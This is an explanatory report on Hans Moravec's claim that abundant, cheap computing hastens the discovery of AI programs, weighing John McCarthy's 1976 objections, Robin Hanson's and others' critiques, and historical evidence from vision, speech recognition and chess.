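# Does cheap computing power speed up the discovery of AI software? Hans Moravec's reply to the software skeptics

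## What does the reply claim, and which objection does it answer?

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) start from the fairly regular rate at which computers have become faster and cheaper over the decades. Forecasters estimate how much computing a human brain does, then extend the trend to find the year when a machine of that capacity will be affordable. Skeptics object that a fast machine does nothing intelligent without the right program, and that nobody knows when someone will write it. The roboticist Hans Moravec answered them in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) and *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He argued that abundant computing makes experiments cheap, so researchers will find the right programs soon after the hardware permits. In this report, "the software objection" means the skeptics' point, and "the reply" means the hardware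 optimists' answer to it.

### Hardware, programs and units

Hardware is the physical machine, including its processors, memory and wiring. An algorithm is a method for reaching a result in definite steps, and a program spells out one or more algorithms in a language the machine can execute. Suppose you want to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million names. One algorithm starts at the top and reads down, which takes half a million checks on average. Another opens the list in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats, which takes about twenty. A computer using the second algorithm can be 25,000 times slower than one using the first and still finish in the same time. Skeptics stress the size of that gain, while optimists can point out that the first algorithm takes no insight to invent and works well on a fast enough machine.

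Moravec measured speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. According to Indiana University's *Understand measures of supercomputer performance and storage system capacity*, a person doing one calculation every second would need 31.69 years to match what a machine doing a billion calculations a second does in one second. By the same arithmetic, the person would need just under twelve days to match one second at 1 MIPS, and about 3.2 million years to match one second at 100 million MIPS, Moravec's 1998 estimate for matching the human brain.

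MIPS is a rough measure. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange between Moravec and his readers, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that MIPS figures depend heavily on the test program and the processor's design. Moravec answered that he used MIPS as a common notation, and that the standard test suites behind his recent figures usually agreed to within a factor of two. An error of that size matters little to a forecast that spans factors of thousands.

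AI researchers now count a different elementary step, the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. The amount of work in a task is measured in FLOP, and the rate at which a machine does it is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the peak rate of one AI chip, the H800, at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Epoch AI, the research organization that published their analysis, estimates that OpenAI used between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4o. One H800 running at a quarter of its peak rate would need roughly 1,300 years to do even the lower amount, which is why companies run many thousands of chips at once.

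That FLOP total is the model's training compute, all the computation used to train it. (A model here is a program whose behavior depends on numerical settings that training adjusts using examples.) Experiment compute is the computation a research group uses to try out ideas, apart from final training runs and serving users. The two can differ widely. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The remainder covers experiments, but also generating artificial training data and training models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending rather than of FLOP, and a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer FLOP because experiments leave chips idle more often than final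 runs do. The reply is mainly about experiment compute, because its argument depends on how many trials researchers can run.

### The software objection

The software objection is that machine intelligence depends on programs nobody yet knows how to write, so we cannot predict when it will arrive from the growth of hardware. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held a bold version of it. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He added that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and that nobody could therefore predict the date of human-level intelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the objection without making so strong a claim about old machines. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he wrote that the date depends on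 three things: the computing power available, the state of knowledge about algorithms and cognition, and the amount of computing that an intelligent program needs at each level of that knowledge. Someone who knows the halving method can search a long list with a slow machine, and the same may hold, on a far larger scale, for someone who understands thinking. Forecasters can chart the steady growth of computing power but have nothing comparable for the other two, and Yudkowsky argued that ignorance of either is enough to invalidate the date. Neither he nor McCarthy doubted that machine intelligence would arrive eventually.

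### The reply as an argument

Set out in steps, the reply runs as follows:

1. On slow machines, researchers cannot test many of the programs that might work.
2. Faster machines make each test cheaper.
3. Researchers who run more tests find working programs sooner.
4. Therefore working software follows adequate hardware after a short delay.

Moravec reported, for example, that robot vision programs for finding three-dimensional objects in clutter took an hour or so on a 10-MIPS computer. At 10,000 MIPS, the same job takes about four seconds. A researcher who tests one change at a time can run perhaps eight trials in a working day on the slow machine. On the fast one, the limit is how quickly the researcher can think of the next change.

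Premise 2 is simple arithmetic if the tests stay the same size, but they may grow. If researchers use every gain in speed to run larger tests, each test costs as much as before and the number of tests does not rise.

Most of the dispute concerns premise 3, which is true only if a good program is among those people would think to try, and if they can run the number of trials needed to find it. Moravec believed this because evolution had produced intelligence in a limited number of "survival experiments", at most about 10¹⁸ by his estimate, including all the failures, and because he thought engineers had already retraced much of the route. A skeptic can answer that each of evolution's trials was a whole animal living in a real environment, a far richer test than most laboratory runs, and that 10¹⁸ is still an enormous number.

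Even if all three premises are granted, they don't justify the word "short" in the conclusion. They support "sooner than with slower machines", which would be true even if the search shrank from a thousand years to a hundred. The optimist must also assume that the search was already fairly close to success and that nothing else, such as a lack of researchers or data, holds it up. Moravec accepted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, for instance if a few researchers received vast computing power overnight. He still thought that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the circumstances of 1998.

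### Four claims that often run together

Defenders of the reply make at least four claims about what computing power does, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

The floor claim is that below some level of computing power nobody can recognize a good program, because it runs too slowly to finish or on too small a scale to show what it can do. A method that failed on an old machine and then succeeded, almost unchanged, on a faster one would support the claim. To refute it for a given task, someone would have to use the understanding behind a program that works today to write one that does the job on the machines of an earlier period. McCarthy's remark about thirty-year-old computers implies he thought this was possible. A floor sets an earliest date for discovering a program but no latest date, so a person can accept both the floor claim and the software objection. Włodzisław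 Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, took roughly this position in the 1998 commentary, calling speed "just one necessary condition" and the proper structure of the machine another.

Above the floor, more computing may raise the number of ideas that each researcher can try in a year. This trials claim predicts that, of two groups with similar people and unequal machines, the better-equipped group will make more discoveries. The claim would be weakened if the important ideas came from pencil and paper, if groups with small machines found them while better-equipped rivals found nothing, or if machines improved and progress did not because researchers lacked something else. The economist Robin Hanson raised this last possibility with Moravec. Hanson wrote that chess, image analysis and speech recognition had improved along with hardware, but that many AI researchers had long avoided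 those fields because they thought computing speed was the limit there. They chose problems where they thought the limit was how much knowledge their programs contained. If they were right, steady gains in chess are poor evidence about the rest of AI.

Another claim, the crude-program claim, is that with enough computing power a simple program performs as well as a clever one, as reading down the list does on a fast machine. This would shorten the delay because researchers could settle for a simpler program. McCarthy conceded the point for chess, where in his view programs reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". It is unclear how far the claim holds beyond chess. A clean test would be to run the same program on faster machines. If its performance rises to the desired level, the claim holds for that task, and if it levels off below that,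 the task needs a better program. In 2007 McCarthy gave the board game Go as a counterexample, because programs still played it very badly after considerable effort. Programs have since beaten the best human players, but researchers had changed the methods as well as the machines, so we can't tell from the victory alone which change mattered.

The reward claim concerns money and careers. When computing is cheap, programs that need a great deal of it become worth writing, so more people join the search. Moravec expected humanlike machines to make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, and he hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for much of the experimentation on the way. If the claim is right, investment should rise after computing becomes cheap and before the programs work. If investment rose only after the programs worked, the reward would explain little. Heavy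 spending that produced no working programs would also count against the claim, but only if the hardware was already adequate. Duch mentioned the Fifth Generation, a Japanese government project of the 1980s whose promoters stressed how many logical inferences per second their machines would perform. He thought little had come of it. Moravec explained similar failures among the large government projects of the 1960s, including automatic translation, by saying that the shortage of computing power was then too great for money to overcome.

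### Why "soon" needs a number and a starting date

Moravec's reply can be tested only if it includes a limit on how many years after the hardware arrives the software should appear. Without a limit, an optimist can respond to ten years without a program by asking for ten more. The limit also has to be short enough to distinguish the reply from the view that the discovery of ideas doesn't depend on hardware. Even if that view were true, some ideas would still be discovered within forty years of any given machine, so a forty-year limit would test almost nothing. A five-year limit would be a better test because the software could well take longer.

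The starting date for measuring how long the software took depends partly on which computer is considered. Moravec wrote in 1998 that the largest supercomputers would have more than enough power to match a human mind within a decade, and that cheap machines would have it in the 2020s. He preferred the later date for practical purposes because he thought nobody would tie up a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. A program that appeared in 2023 would have taken fifteen years if measured from the supercomputer, but hardly any time if measured from the cheap machine. Hanson similarly asked whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer or on the most powerful one available to any researcher.

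The starting date also depends on how much computing the task requires. Sandberg's rough alternative estimate for the brain was 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's. If computing power at a given price doubles every year, as Moravec believed it was doing in the late 1990s, the higher estimate makes the starting date almost seven years later. If it doubles every two years, the date is about thirteen years later. Uncertainty about the brain's computing power can therefore shift the starting date by more than the delay that the test is supposed to measure.

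For a narrower task, such as reading handwriting, the dates are easier to fix, but a fair test needs an estimate of the required computing speed made beforehand, or evidence that some program could have done the task on a slower machine. The first program to do a task necessarily ran on a machine that existed at the time, and often on a new one. Anyone who takes that machine's speed as the requirement will therefore find a short delay in every case, whatever the true relation between hardware and ideas. Hanson wanted Moravec to go further and give the number of trials that success would take, the cost of each, and how that number varies with the number of researchers. With those figures an optimist could calculate the delay instead of asserting that it will be short.

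## How did Moravec first argue for the reply, and why did John McCarthy disagree?

In 1976 Moravec was working on computer vision at Stanford University, and McCarthy was his adviser. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy already thought the field lacked ideas rather than speed, and jokingly put the shortage at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec drew the opposite conclusion from his own programs, because the PDP-10, the standard computer for AI research, was far too slow to do even simple vision at the speed of the eye. He set out his case in the essay of 12 May 1976.

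### The comparison with flight

Nature has produced several intelligent species, and Moravec took this as a sign that engineers could produce intelligence too, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible. He argued that flight had to wait for engines. Designers such as Samuel Langley, whose steam-powered aircraft had too little power for their weight, found the problem "heartbreakingly difficult", but with enough power even a shingle will fly. Once mediocre airplanes were flying, people could use them to study lift and turbulence, and within a few decades airplanes far surpassed birds. Moravec expected AI to develop in the same order, with power first, then crude machines that worked, then refinement.

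A shingle can fly because a flat board held at an angle to the wind produces some lift. A powerful engine can make up for its poor shape, but no engine would help a wing that produced no lift. The comparison holds only if AI researchers already had programs of roughly the right form that were merely too slow. Moravec thought they did, writing that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that only the machines made them impractical.

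Brute force means working through all the possibilities, as in reading down the list of names. A brute-force chess program would follow every sequence of moves to the end of the game, then pick the move with the best guaranteed result. The program is short and would play perfectly, but there are so many sequences that even a computer a million times faster would not finish. Brute force therefore helps only where faster machines can finish the whole job. Moravec complained that researchers who could not run brute-force programs spent their time looking for methods that needed less computation, even where they had no evidence that any existed. He called this honorable science but a slow way to get the job done, like designing the best possible airplane from first principles.

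Moravec argued that with more processing power, rival schemes "could be compared by experiment", and the results would often suggest improvements. This is the earliest form of the trials claim. He also expected faster machines to take over some of the researchers' work. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and finding a very efficient translation takes a lot of computing. Moravec estimated that a program in interpreted Lisp, a convenient language for AI work, needed 10 to 100 times as much computing power as one written directly in machine instructions, which took far longer to write. A good enough compiler would let researchers write in Lisp and get close to the speed of machine code. He hoped for similar help from MACSYMA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) system that did symbolic algebra and calculus and so could speed up theoretical work.

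Researchers would then use the better tools to improve the tools. Moravec imagined "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement" and ending up as clever as anything the theorists would have designed, but sooner. He did not say how much sooner. The compiler can also provide the factor of 10 to 100 only once, because that gain ends when its code matches the best handwritten code.

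### How slow was the PDP-10?

Moravec compared the machine with the human visual system. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, so he treated its signal as a million-pixel image renewed ten times a second. Neurons near the retina perform simple operations on the image, such as finding edges. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation, so he assumed it performs about a thousand operations on each image. At ten images a second, that makes 10,000 operations a second, each covering a million pixels.

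On the PDP-10, a carefully handwritten program took at least 10 seconds to perform one simple operation, subtracting the local average from each pixel, on a 256 by 256 image. A million-pixel image is about 16 times as large, so it would take 160 seconds. The computer would need 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million seconds, or 18.5 days, to do what the visual system does in one second. Moravec then reduced the ratio from 1.6 million to 100,000, because a general-purpose computer can skip operations on parts of the picture that do not need them.

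Moravec made a separate estimate for the whole brain. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each of which either fires or does not and can change state a thousand times a second, giving 40 trillion binary changes a second. He rated the PDP-10 on the same scale by counting how many different states its instructions could lead to. This gave 27 million bits per second as an extreme upper bound, and 8.5 million after he allowed for different instruction sequences that lead to the same state. The brain's figure is 1.5 million times the higher PDP-10 figure and nearly 5 million times the lower one. Moravec summarized the gap as about a million.

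Both calculations assume that neurons do useful work efficiently. If a good program could skip much of that work, both estimates are too high, so their rough agreement is only a weak check. They also estimate how much computing the brain does without identifying the program. Scientists had studied the operations near the retina in some detail, but for the deeper layers Moravec assumed a similar amount of computing per unit of thickness without being able to say what was computed.

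Moravec thought engineers could close the million-fold gap in ten years. In 1976, $1,000 would buy a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected it to fall a hundredfold over the next five years, as manufacturers began putting processors into consumer products, and tenfold in the five years after that. By 1986, a million dollars would then buy the equivalent of a million small computers. At the established rate, this would have taken until 1991. Moravec also designed a network through which every processor could send messages to any other, and he expected it to cost about as much as the processors.

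The ten-year forecast was for hardware. In a later version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec asked readers to suppose that software development "keeps pace", adding that it should become easier because big computers greatly help programmers. In a companion article, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he acknowledged that the time needed to write the right programs was "a matter of controversy". He suggested 2010 for truly smart machines, by analogy with the pace of evolution.

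### McCarthy's comments

McCarthy listed his objections in short notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), in a file dated 29 May, seventeen days after the essay's date. He saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time could produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the existing processing power, a thousand times what Moravec considered necessary. He also thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and "perhaps" human-level vision.

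McCarthy's doubt about current ideas is much easier to defend than his confidence in current machines. He could doubt the ideas simply because nobody had shown them to be sufficient. But he could be right about the machines only if an efficient program for intelligence exists, and he gives no argument in his notes that one does. Moravec's complaint about looking for efficient methods without evidence applies here. The brain is no evidence that a PDP-10 would be enough, since by Moravec's estimate the brain is a million times more powerful.

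McCarthy nevertheless granted that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase. This is consistent with his view that existing machines were fast enough, because they might have been able to run an intelligent program that people could find only with better machines. Similarly, a navigator can look up a number in a printed table in seconds, although the table took years to calculate. McCarthy's concession is therefore compatible with the trials claim, but he doubted current ideas and so did not think that more power alone would be enough.

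McCarthy objected more sharply to the sentence about known brute-force solutions, which he called "simply false". His objection reflected a disagreement with Moravec about the purpose of AI research. McCarthy held in 2007 that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to match people at a task, its designers do not understand the mechanisms needed to do the task efficiently. By that standard, a brute-force success leaves the scientific problem unsolved. In the last section of his 1976 essay, Moravec had attacked the similar view that AI should resemble theoretical physics, with researchers finding the laws of intelligence first and building machines afterward. He thought the problems were mostly engineering problems of scale and complexity. He asked where space travel would be if Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building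 any rockets.

In the same section, Moravec conceded that computers had improved tenfold every five years since the early days of AI, and that the results had still been "embarrassingly sparse". He attributed this to the size of the remaining gap, but McCarthy could equally have cited this record as a sign that researchers lacked something other than speed.

### A demonstration in slow motion

McCarthy used Moravec's own figures to propose a test. If full vision takes a thousand operations per image, and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each operation, the machine can fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. The KL-10, a newer model of the PDP-10, would need 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If the brute-force solution was known, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate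 it on a picture, even if slowly.

This calculation favors Moravec because it omits the saving from skipping unnecessary operations, which Moravec had put at a factor of 16 and McCarthy thought should be larger. A factor of 16 would cut the KL-10's time to 33 minutes.

A shortage of memory would probably have made a single demonstration inconvenient without preventing it. Moravec had noted that a million-pixel image might not fit in the PDP-10, and he later recalled that vision research had needed far more memory as well as more speed. But his laboratory's machine could exchange 6.4 million bits per second with a disk. At eight bits per pixel, fetching a whole image would have added just over a second to an operation that took 160 seconds.

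The more likely obstacle is that nobody knew which thousand operations to run. McCarthy's test is therefore a strong test of whether brute-force solutions were known, and Moravec does not seem to have met it. The 1978 version repeats the disputed sentence word for word, although Moravec softened another claim. In 1976 he expected people to match nature's success with intelligence "in short order", but by 1978 he expected this to take about as long as other technological accomplishments.

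The test does much less to undermine the claim that faster machines speed up the search. Running a known program once shows whether it works, but researchers looking for an unknown one have to run many that fail. Moravec added an example from his own work in 1978. He was trying to make a vehicle with a television camera drive itself around obstacles, and his program took several minutes to process each image. He often needed tens of images to tell whether a change had improved the program, so a single comparison took hours. Other changes would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, and their test runs would have lasted days or weeks. Some of these, such as taking pictures at shorter intervals, needed very little programming, and he thought they were almost certain to help.

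The same arithmetic applies to McCarthy's nine-hour picture. Suppose a researcher needs thirty pictures to judge each change. Judging one change then takes eleven days on a KL-10 with no other users, and judging a thousand takes thirty years. On a machine a million times as fast as the original PDP-10, judging a thousand takes 80 minutes. The figure of a thousand is only an illustration, since neither man estimated how many changes a researcher would need to judge.

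Moravec gave a reason to think the number of possible designs might be manageable. The number grows exponentially with the number of components, but he noted that designers can work in stages, perfecting small assemblies and then combining them. A design with thirty components and ten options for each has 10³⁰ possible versions. Testing ten groups of three components separately reduces this to 1,000 options per group, or 10,000 in all, plus the work of fitting the groups together. Moravec accepted that the result would probably be less efficient than the best possible design and use more components. Abundant computing makes that waste tolerable, which is the crude-program claim again. But this reduction depends on knowing how to divide intelligence into parts that can be tested separately, and that may be one of the ideas McCarthy thought were missing.

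### Seeing and reasoning

McCarthy had been less sure about vision than about intelligence in general, and Moravec later made a similar distinction. In a 2000 essay, he allowed that the skeptics' position, that the hardware is adequate and only concepts are missing, can seem plausible for reasoning, but he called it "preposterous" for sensing. A reasoning problem may involve only a few facts and rules, while the eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second. Moravec estimated that an efficient program needs more than 100 calculations to decide whether there is an edge at one point of an image. Doing this for a million points, ten times a second, takes at least a billion calculations a second. The PDP-10 executed about a million instructions a second, so one second of this work would have taken it at least a quarter of an hour.

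This is a good argument that no PDP-10 could have steered a robot by humanlike vision in real time, provided the robot has to examine every point. It does not rule out a slow-motion demonstration on stored pictures, which is all McCarthy had asked for.

By 2000 Moravec also accepted that a highly abstract program with humanlike intelligence might run on existing computers, although finding it might take "lifetimes of work by world-class geniuses". At the other extreme, researchers with a wiring diagram of a brain and good models of its neurons could simulate it cell by cell, which would require far more computing power but much less insight into how thinking works. Moravec expected the quickest route to lie between these extremes, with robots' perception improving step by step as their computers grew more powerful.

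## Did AI stand still from 1960 to 1990 because its computers did?

In 1976 Moravec forecast that by 1986 a million dollars would buy enough computing to match a brain. In 1986 AI researchers were still using computers about as fast as the PDP-10, and many of them later took the field's slow progress to mean that intelligent machines were centuries away. In his 1998 paper, Moravec blamed the computers, writing that computer power in general had grown a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990 while the power available to an AI program had stayed near 1 MIPS. The power available to AI programs then rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognize speech and drive vehicles across country. If he was right, thirty years of poor results are weak evidence that intelligence needs undiscovered ideas, because researchers had hardly begun to try their existing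 ideas on faster machines.

### Lower prices instead of higher speeds

The hundred-thousandfold rise was in computing power per dollar. Moravec put the doubling time at two years until about 1980 and at eighteen months in the 1980s. At those rates, computing power per dollar grew about a thousandfold from 1960 to 1980 and another hundredfold by 1990. AI researchers took almost all of this gain as cheaper machines. The table lists typical machines, with figures from the 1998 paper except for the price of the PDP-10, which comes from *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec's outline of a chapter in his book of that year.

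| Period | Typical machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | comparable to a 1998 supercomputer | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | about $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 | about $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

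The few AI centers of the 1950s had the largest computers of the day. Their first reasoning and translation programs disappointed, but the American government, surprised by the Soviet Sputnik satellite in 1957, kept supporting AI moderately in case it suddenly succeeded. Military funding fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, so laboratories used aging PDP-10s for almost all of the 1970s. Funding returned in the early 1980s, but more groups shared it, and many bought a VAX. A few years later, individual researchers could have their own Sun-3 workstations.

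The speed of individual machines therefore plateaued, while the field's total computing power grew as machines multiplied. Many users shared a PDP-10 and had to wait for one another. A researcher with a Sun-3 had a processor of about the same speed all day and could run many more experiments. If the trials claim were right, progress should have been faster in the 1980s, yet Moravec counted the decade as part of the stagnation. His history fits the floor claim better, because if a program needs 100 MIPS to show what it can do, a hundred researchers with 1 MIPS each are no closer to recognizing it than one researcher is.

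The end of the plateau is less sharp than the round dates imply. Elsewhere in the same paper, Moravec wrote that widely available computers reached 10 MIPS at the close of the 1980s. In *Power and Presence* he put personal computers at 10 MIPS by 1993, 30 by 1995 and over 100 in 1997, somewhat behind the paper's series for AI programs. A few years' difference hardly affects a thirty-year plateau, but it matters more for judging whether the software came soon after the hardware, because by Moravec's estimate computing power doubled every year in the 1990s.

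### Vision, reading and speech

Moravec matched computer speeds to what thirty years of vision research had achieved. With 1 MIPS, a program could track a white line or a white spot on a mottled background in live video. With 10 MIPS, it could follow complex gray patches, as guided weapons and early self-driving vans did. Following something as unpredictable as a road took 100 MIPS, and Carnegie Mellon University's experimental vehicle Navlab had recently done this on long trips. Moravec expected 1,000 MIPS to give a robot a coarse three-dimensional sense of its surroundings, and 10,000 MIPS to let it find three-dimensional objects in clutter.

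These are the speeds programs need to do a task in real time, but researchers may discover the programs on much slower machines. For example, programs for finding objects in clutter already existed in 1998, and researchers had developed them with a thousandth of the speed a working robot would need. Slow machines must have made that research tedious, but they didn't prevent it.

Moravec's account of character recognition is more relevant to discovery, because the methods changed as the machines improved. Good programs for reading printed and typewritten text appeared at about 10 MIPS. They used hand-built detectors for parts of letters and learned very little. Programs that could learn unusual typestyles from examples appeared above 100 MIPS, and the best programs of 1998 learned everything from examples. Handwriting recognition developed similarly.

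Moravec explained the change by the number of settings in a program. A 1-MIPS program has to get the most out of every instruction, which is best done by careful hand-coding. A 100-MIPS program can compare its input with a wide range of hypotheses, but it has more settings than a programmer can adjust well, so learning works better. If a program can learn the differences between typestyles from examples, nobody has to discover them first, and computing power can replace some of the human insight that the software skeptics consider necessary.

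Learning programs also need examples, however. In 1992 Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which could transcribe continuous speech from arbitrary English speakers with a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special sound-processing circuitry. Its word detectors were statistical tables that a learning program had derived from hundreds of hours of speech, recorded by thousands of volunteers whom the group had attracted with pizza and ice cream. Faster processors made it practical to process the recordings, but people still had to make them. Moravec did not say when researchers had invented these learning methods, or whether anyone had tried them on slower machines and failed. Without that history, the rise of learning alongside computing power suggests a connection, but we can't tell which ideas depended on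 faster hardware.

Moravec gave one example from abstract reasoning, where McCarthy's view seemed more plausible. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture by Herbert Robbins that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken almost five years. A laboratory could have done that in principle, but it would have had to tie up a machine all that time with no assurance that a proof existed.

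### Chess kept its large machines

Chess offers something like a comparison group. Winning programs brought their sponsors publicity, so from 1960 on, companies including IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel lent their best machines to chess programmers. While most AI programs had about 1 MIPS, chess programs ran on supercomputers or special machines of comparable power, and they improved steadily. Moravec's chart shows their ratings on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, rising from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

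Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue, while playing chess, at about 3 million MIPS. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a magazine article of the time, supports this conversion. It put a leading PC program at 15,000 to 20,000 positions a second, which converts to 240 to 320 MIPS, a plausible speed for a good machine of the time. Deep Blue's search for an average three-minute tournament move would have taken eighteen years on a 1-MIPS computer, so researchers in 1980 could not have played its games on a VAX, however well they understood chess.

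Moravec attributed the rise in chess ratings to "a handful of good ideas, culled by trial and error", to stored openings and endings, to well-adjusted scoring of positions, and "especially" to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. Figures in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, allow a rough check of how much that increase contributed. One estimate is that a sixfold increase in speed lets a program look one level deeper into the tree of moves, so a ten-million-fold increase adds nine levels. Ken Thompson, who built the chess computer Belle, played versions of it against each other to isolate the effect of speed, and found that each level added about 200 Elo points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000. At that rate, nine levels would add 1,800 points, nearly the whole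 rise from 800 to 2,700.

That calculation overstates the hardware's contribution. Thompson found that each extra level of search added less above 2,000. The last 700 points lie in that range, so better software probably supplied a good part of them. The sixfold figure also depends on software. A typical chess position offers far more than six legal moves, and a program can search a level deeper for so little extra work only because programmers found ways to skip most lines of play. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, wrote in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that speed was important "though secondary", and that a faster design had seemed too risky in the time left before the 1997 match.

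Chess is also an imperfect comparison group because it had other advantages. Moravec noted that its prestige attracted talented programmers and machine designers as well as computers. Chess programmers could measure the effect of every change by playing games, and they did not need to collect facts about the world. The steady progress in chess shows that a field with fast machines could advance while others stalled, but it is weaker evidence that the others would have advanced with the same machines.

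### The median machine or the best one?

Hanson asked whether the median or the best computer matters, and either answer posed a problem for Moravec. If the median matters, Hanson wrote, funders could speed up progress greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the others. If the best computer matters, Moravec had to show that the best one in AI stayed near 1 MIPS until 1990. Hanson doubted this because he thought AI researchers had used Connection Machines before then. These computers, made by Thinking Machines, had thousands of small processors working in parallel.

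Moravec replied that only a few exceptional fields had supercomputer power. Most supercomputers were designing nuclear weapons or breaking codes, and the ones that played chess were being tested before delivery to the weapons laboratories. Several AI centers had received CM-2 Connection Machines, but Moravec had found them disappointing. During a sabbatical at Thinking Machines in 1992, he tried to run a robot mapping program on a CM-2 with 4,096 processors. The program combined sensor readings with a map of the robot's surroundings, which required repeatedly aligning two grids. He tried half a dozen arrangements, but the processors spent so much time communicating that he never got more than about 40 MIPS. Two workstations like the 20 MIPS one on his desk would have matched that, and would have been cheaper and easier to program. He said that other users had the same experience and that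 the CM-2s in AI laboratories got very little use.

This is good evidence that a machine's peak speed can greatly overstate its value for research. Moravec said that the CM-2 worked very well on problems that divide neatly into a grid, so its usefulness depended on the program. Researchers whose ideas suited the machine had a large advantage over those whose ideas did not, and this difference does not show up in a single MIPS figure for the whole field. Researchers were also not always limited to one workstation. Moravec ran learning programs on a few dozen networked computers for weeks over holidays, but he could not routinely use them to control a robot because the other users complained.

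Using the median, Moravec calculated that confiscating the equipment of 99 percent of AI sites and giving it to the other 1 percent would have multiplied each remaining site's computing power by a hundred, an advantage of about seven years. He thought the political fallout would then have cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, the remaining sites would still have come out ahead, and asked whether he endorsed the plan. Moravec said no, and sketched a model in which ten researchers with supercomputers might be too few to make all the discoveries. But if the number of researchers matters, the plateau in machine speed can't by itself explain the plateau in results, because the number of AI researchers grew during those thirty years, which should have helped.

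Moravec also describes ways in which the AI field itself limited its computing power. AI lost access to large computers partly because its early programs had disappointed their funders. A smaller reason he gave was that McCarthy and others thought more power was unnecessary and passed this attitude on to their students. If weak results led to small budgets, and small budgets to slow machines, then AI and its computers would have stagnated together even if the original problem was a lack of ideas. Slow machines might still have prolonged the stagnation, but the matching timing doesn't show how much of it they caused.

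### Fields that lacked knowledge

Hanson's objection about the choice of fields was more fundamental. If many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought knowledge limited progress in other fields, Moravec had shown only that progress followed computing power in fields where almost everyone expected it to.

Moravec replied that the researchers had misjudged their own fields. He thought that McCarthy and the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reproduce intelligence from the conscious surface of human thought. Most intuition is unconscious, he argued, and needs trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether Moravec's claim might fail for the work of acquiring that knowledge. Moravec restated his belief that computing power set the pace, but added that bigger systems would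 need much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet done, which comes close to conceding Hanson's point.

Duch made a similar complaint. Besides the speed-centered Fifth Generation project, he listed classical problems that he doubted speed or memory would solve, including representing complex knowledge, building a large enough store of common sense, and representing time and space. He considered chess relatively simple because its structure was already clear, Go much harder, and everyday thinking harder still.

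Moravec answered that a mouse could not achieve human intelligence even though its brain is only a thousand times smaller than ours, while AI's computers had been a hundred million times too weak. He added that mobile robots had gone from failing to cross a room reliably in the 1980s to driving across country. The mouse example shows why scale may be necessary, but Duch had already agreed that it was. The failure of the Fifth Generation project doesn't settle the disagreement either, because by Moravec's estimate its machines were far too weak for human-level intelligence, so he would have expected it to fall short even with excellent programs.

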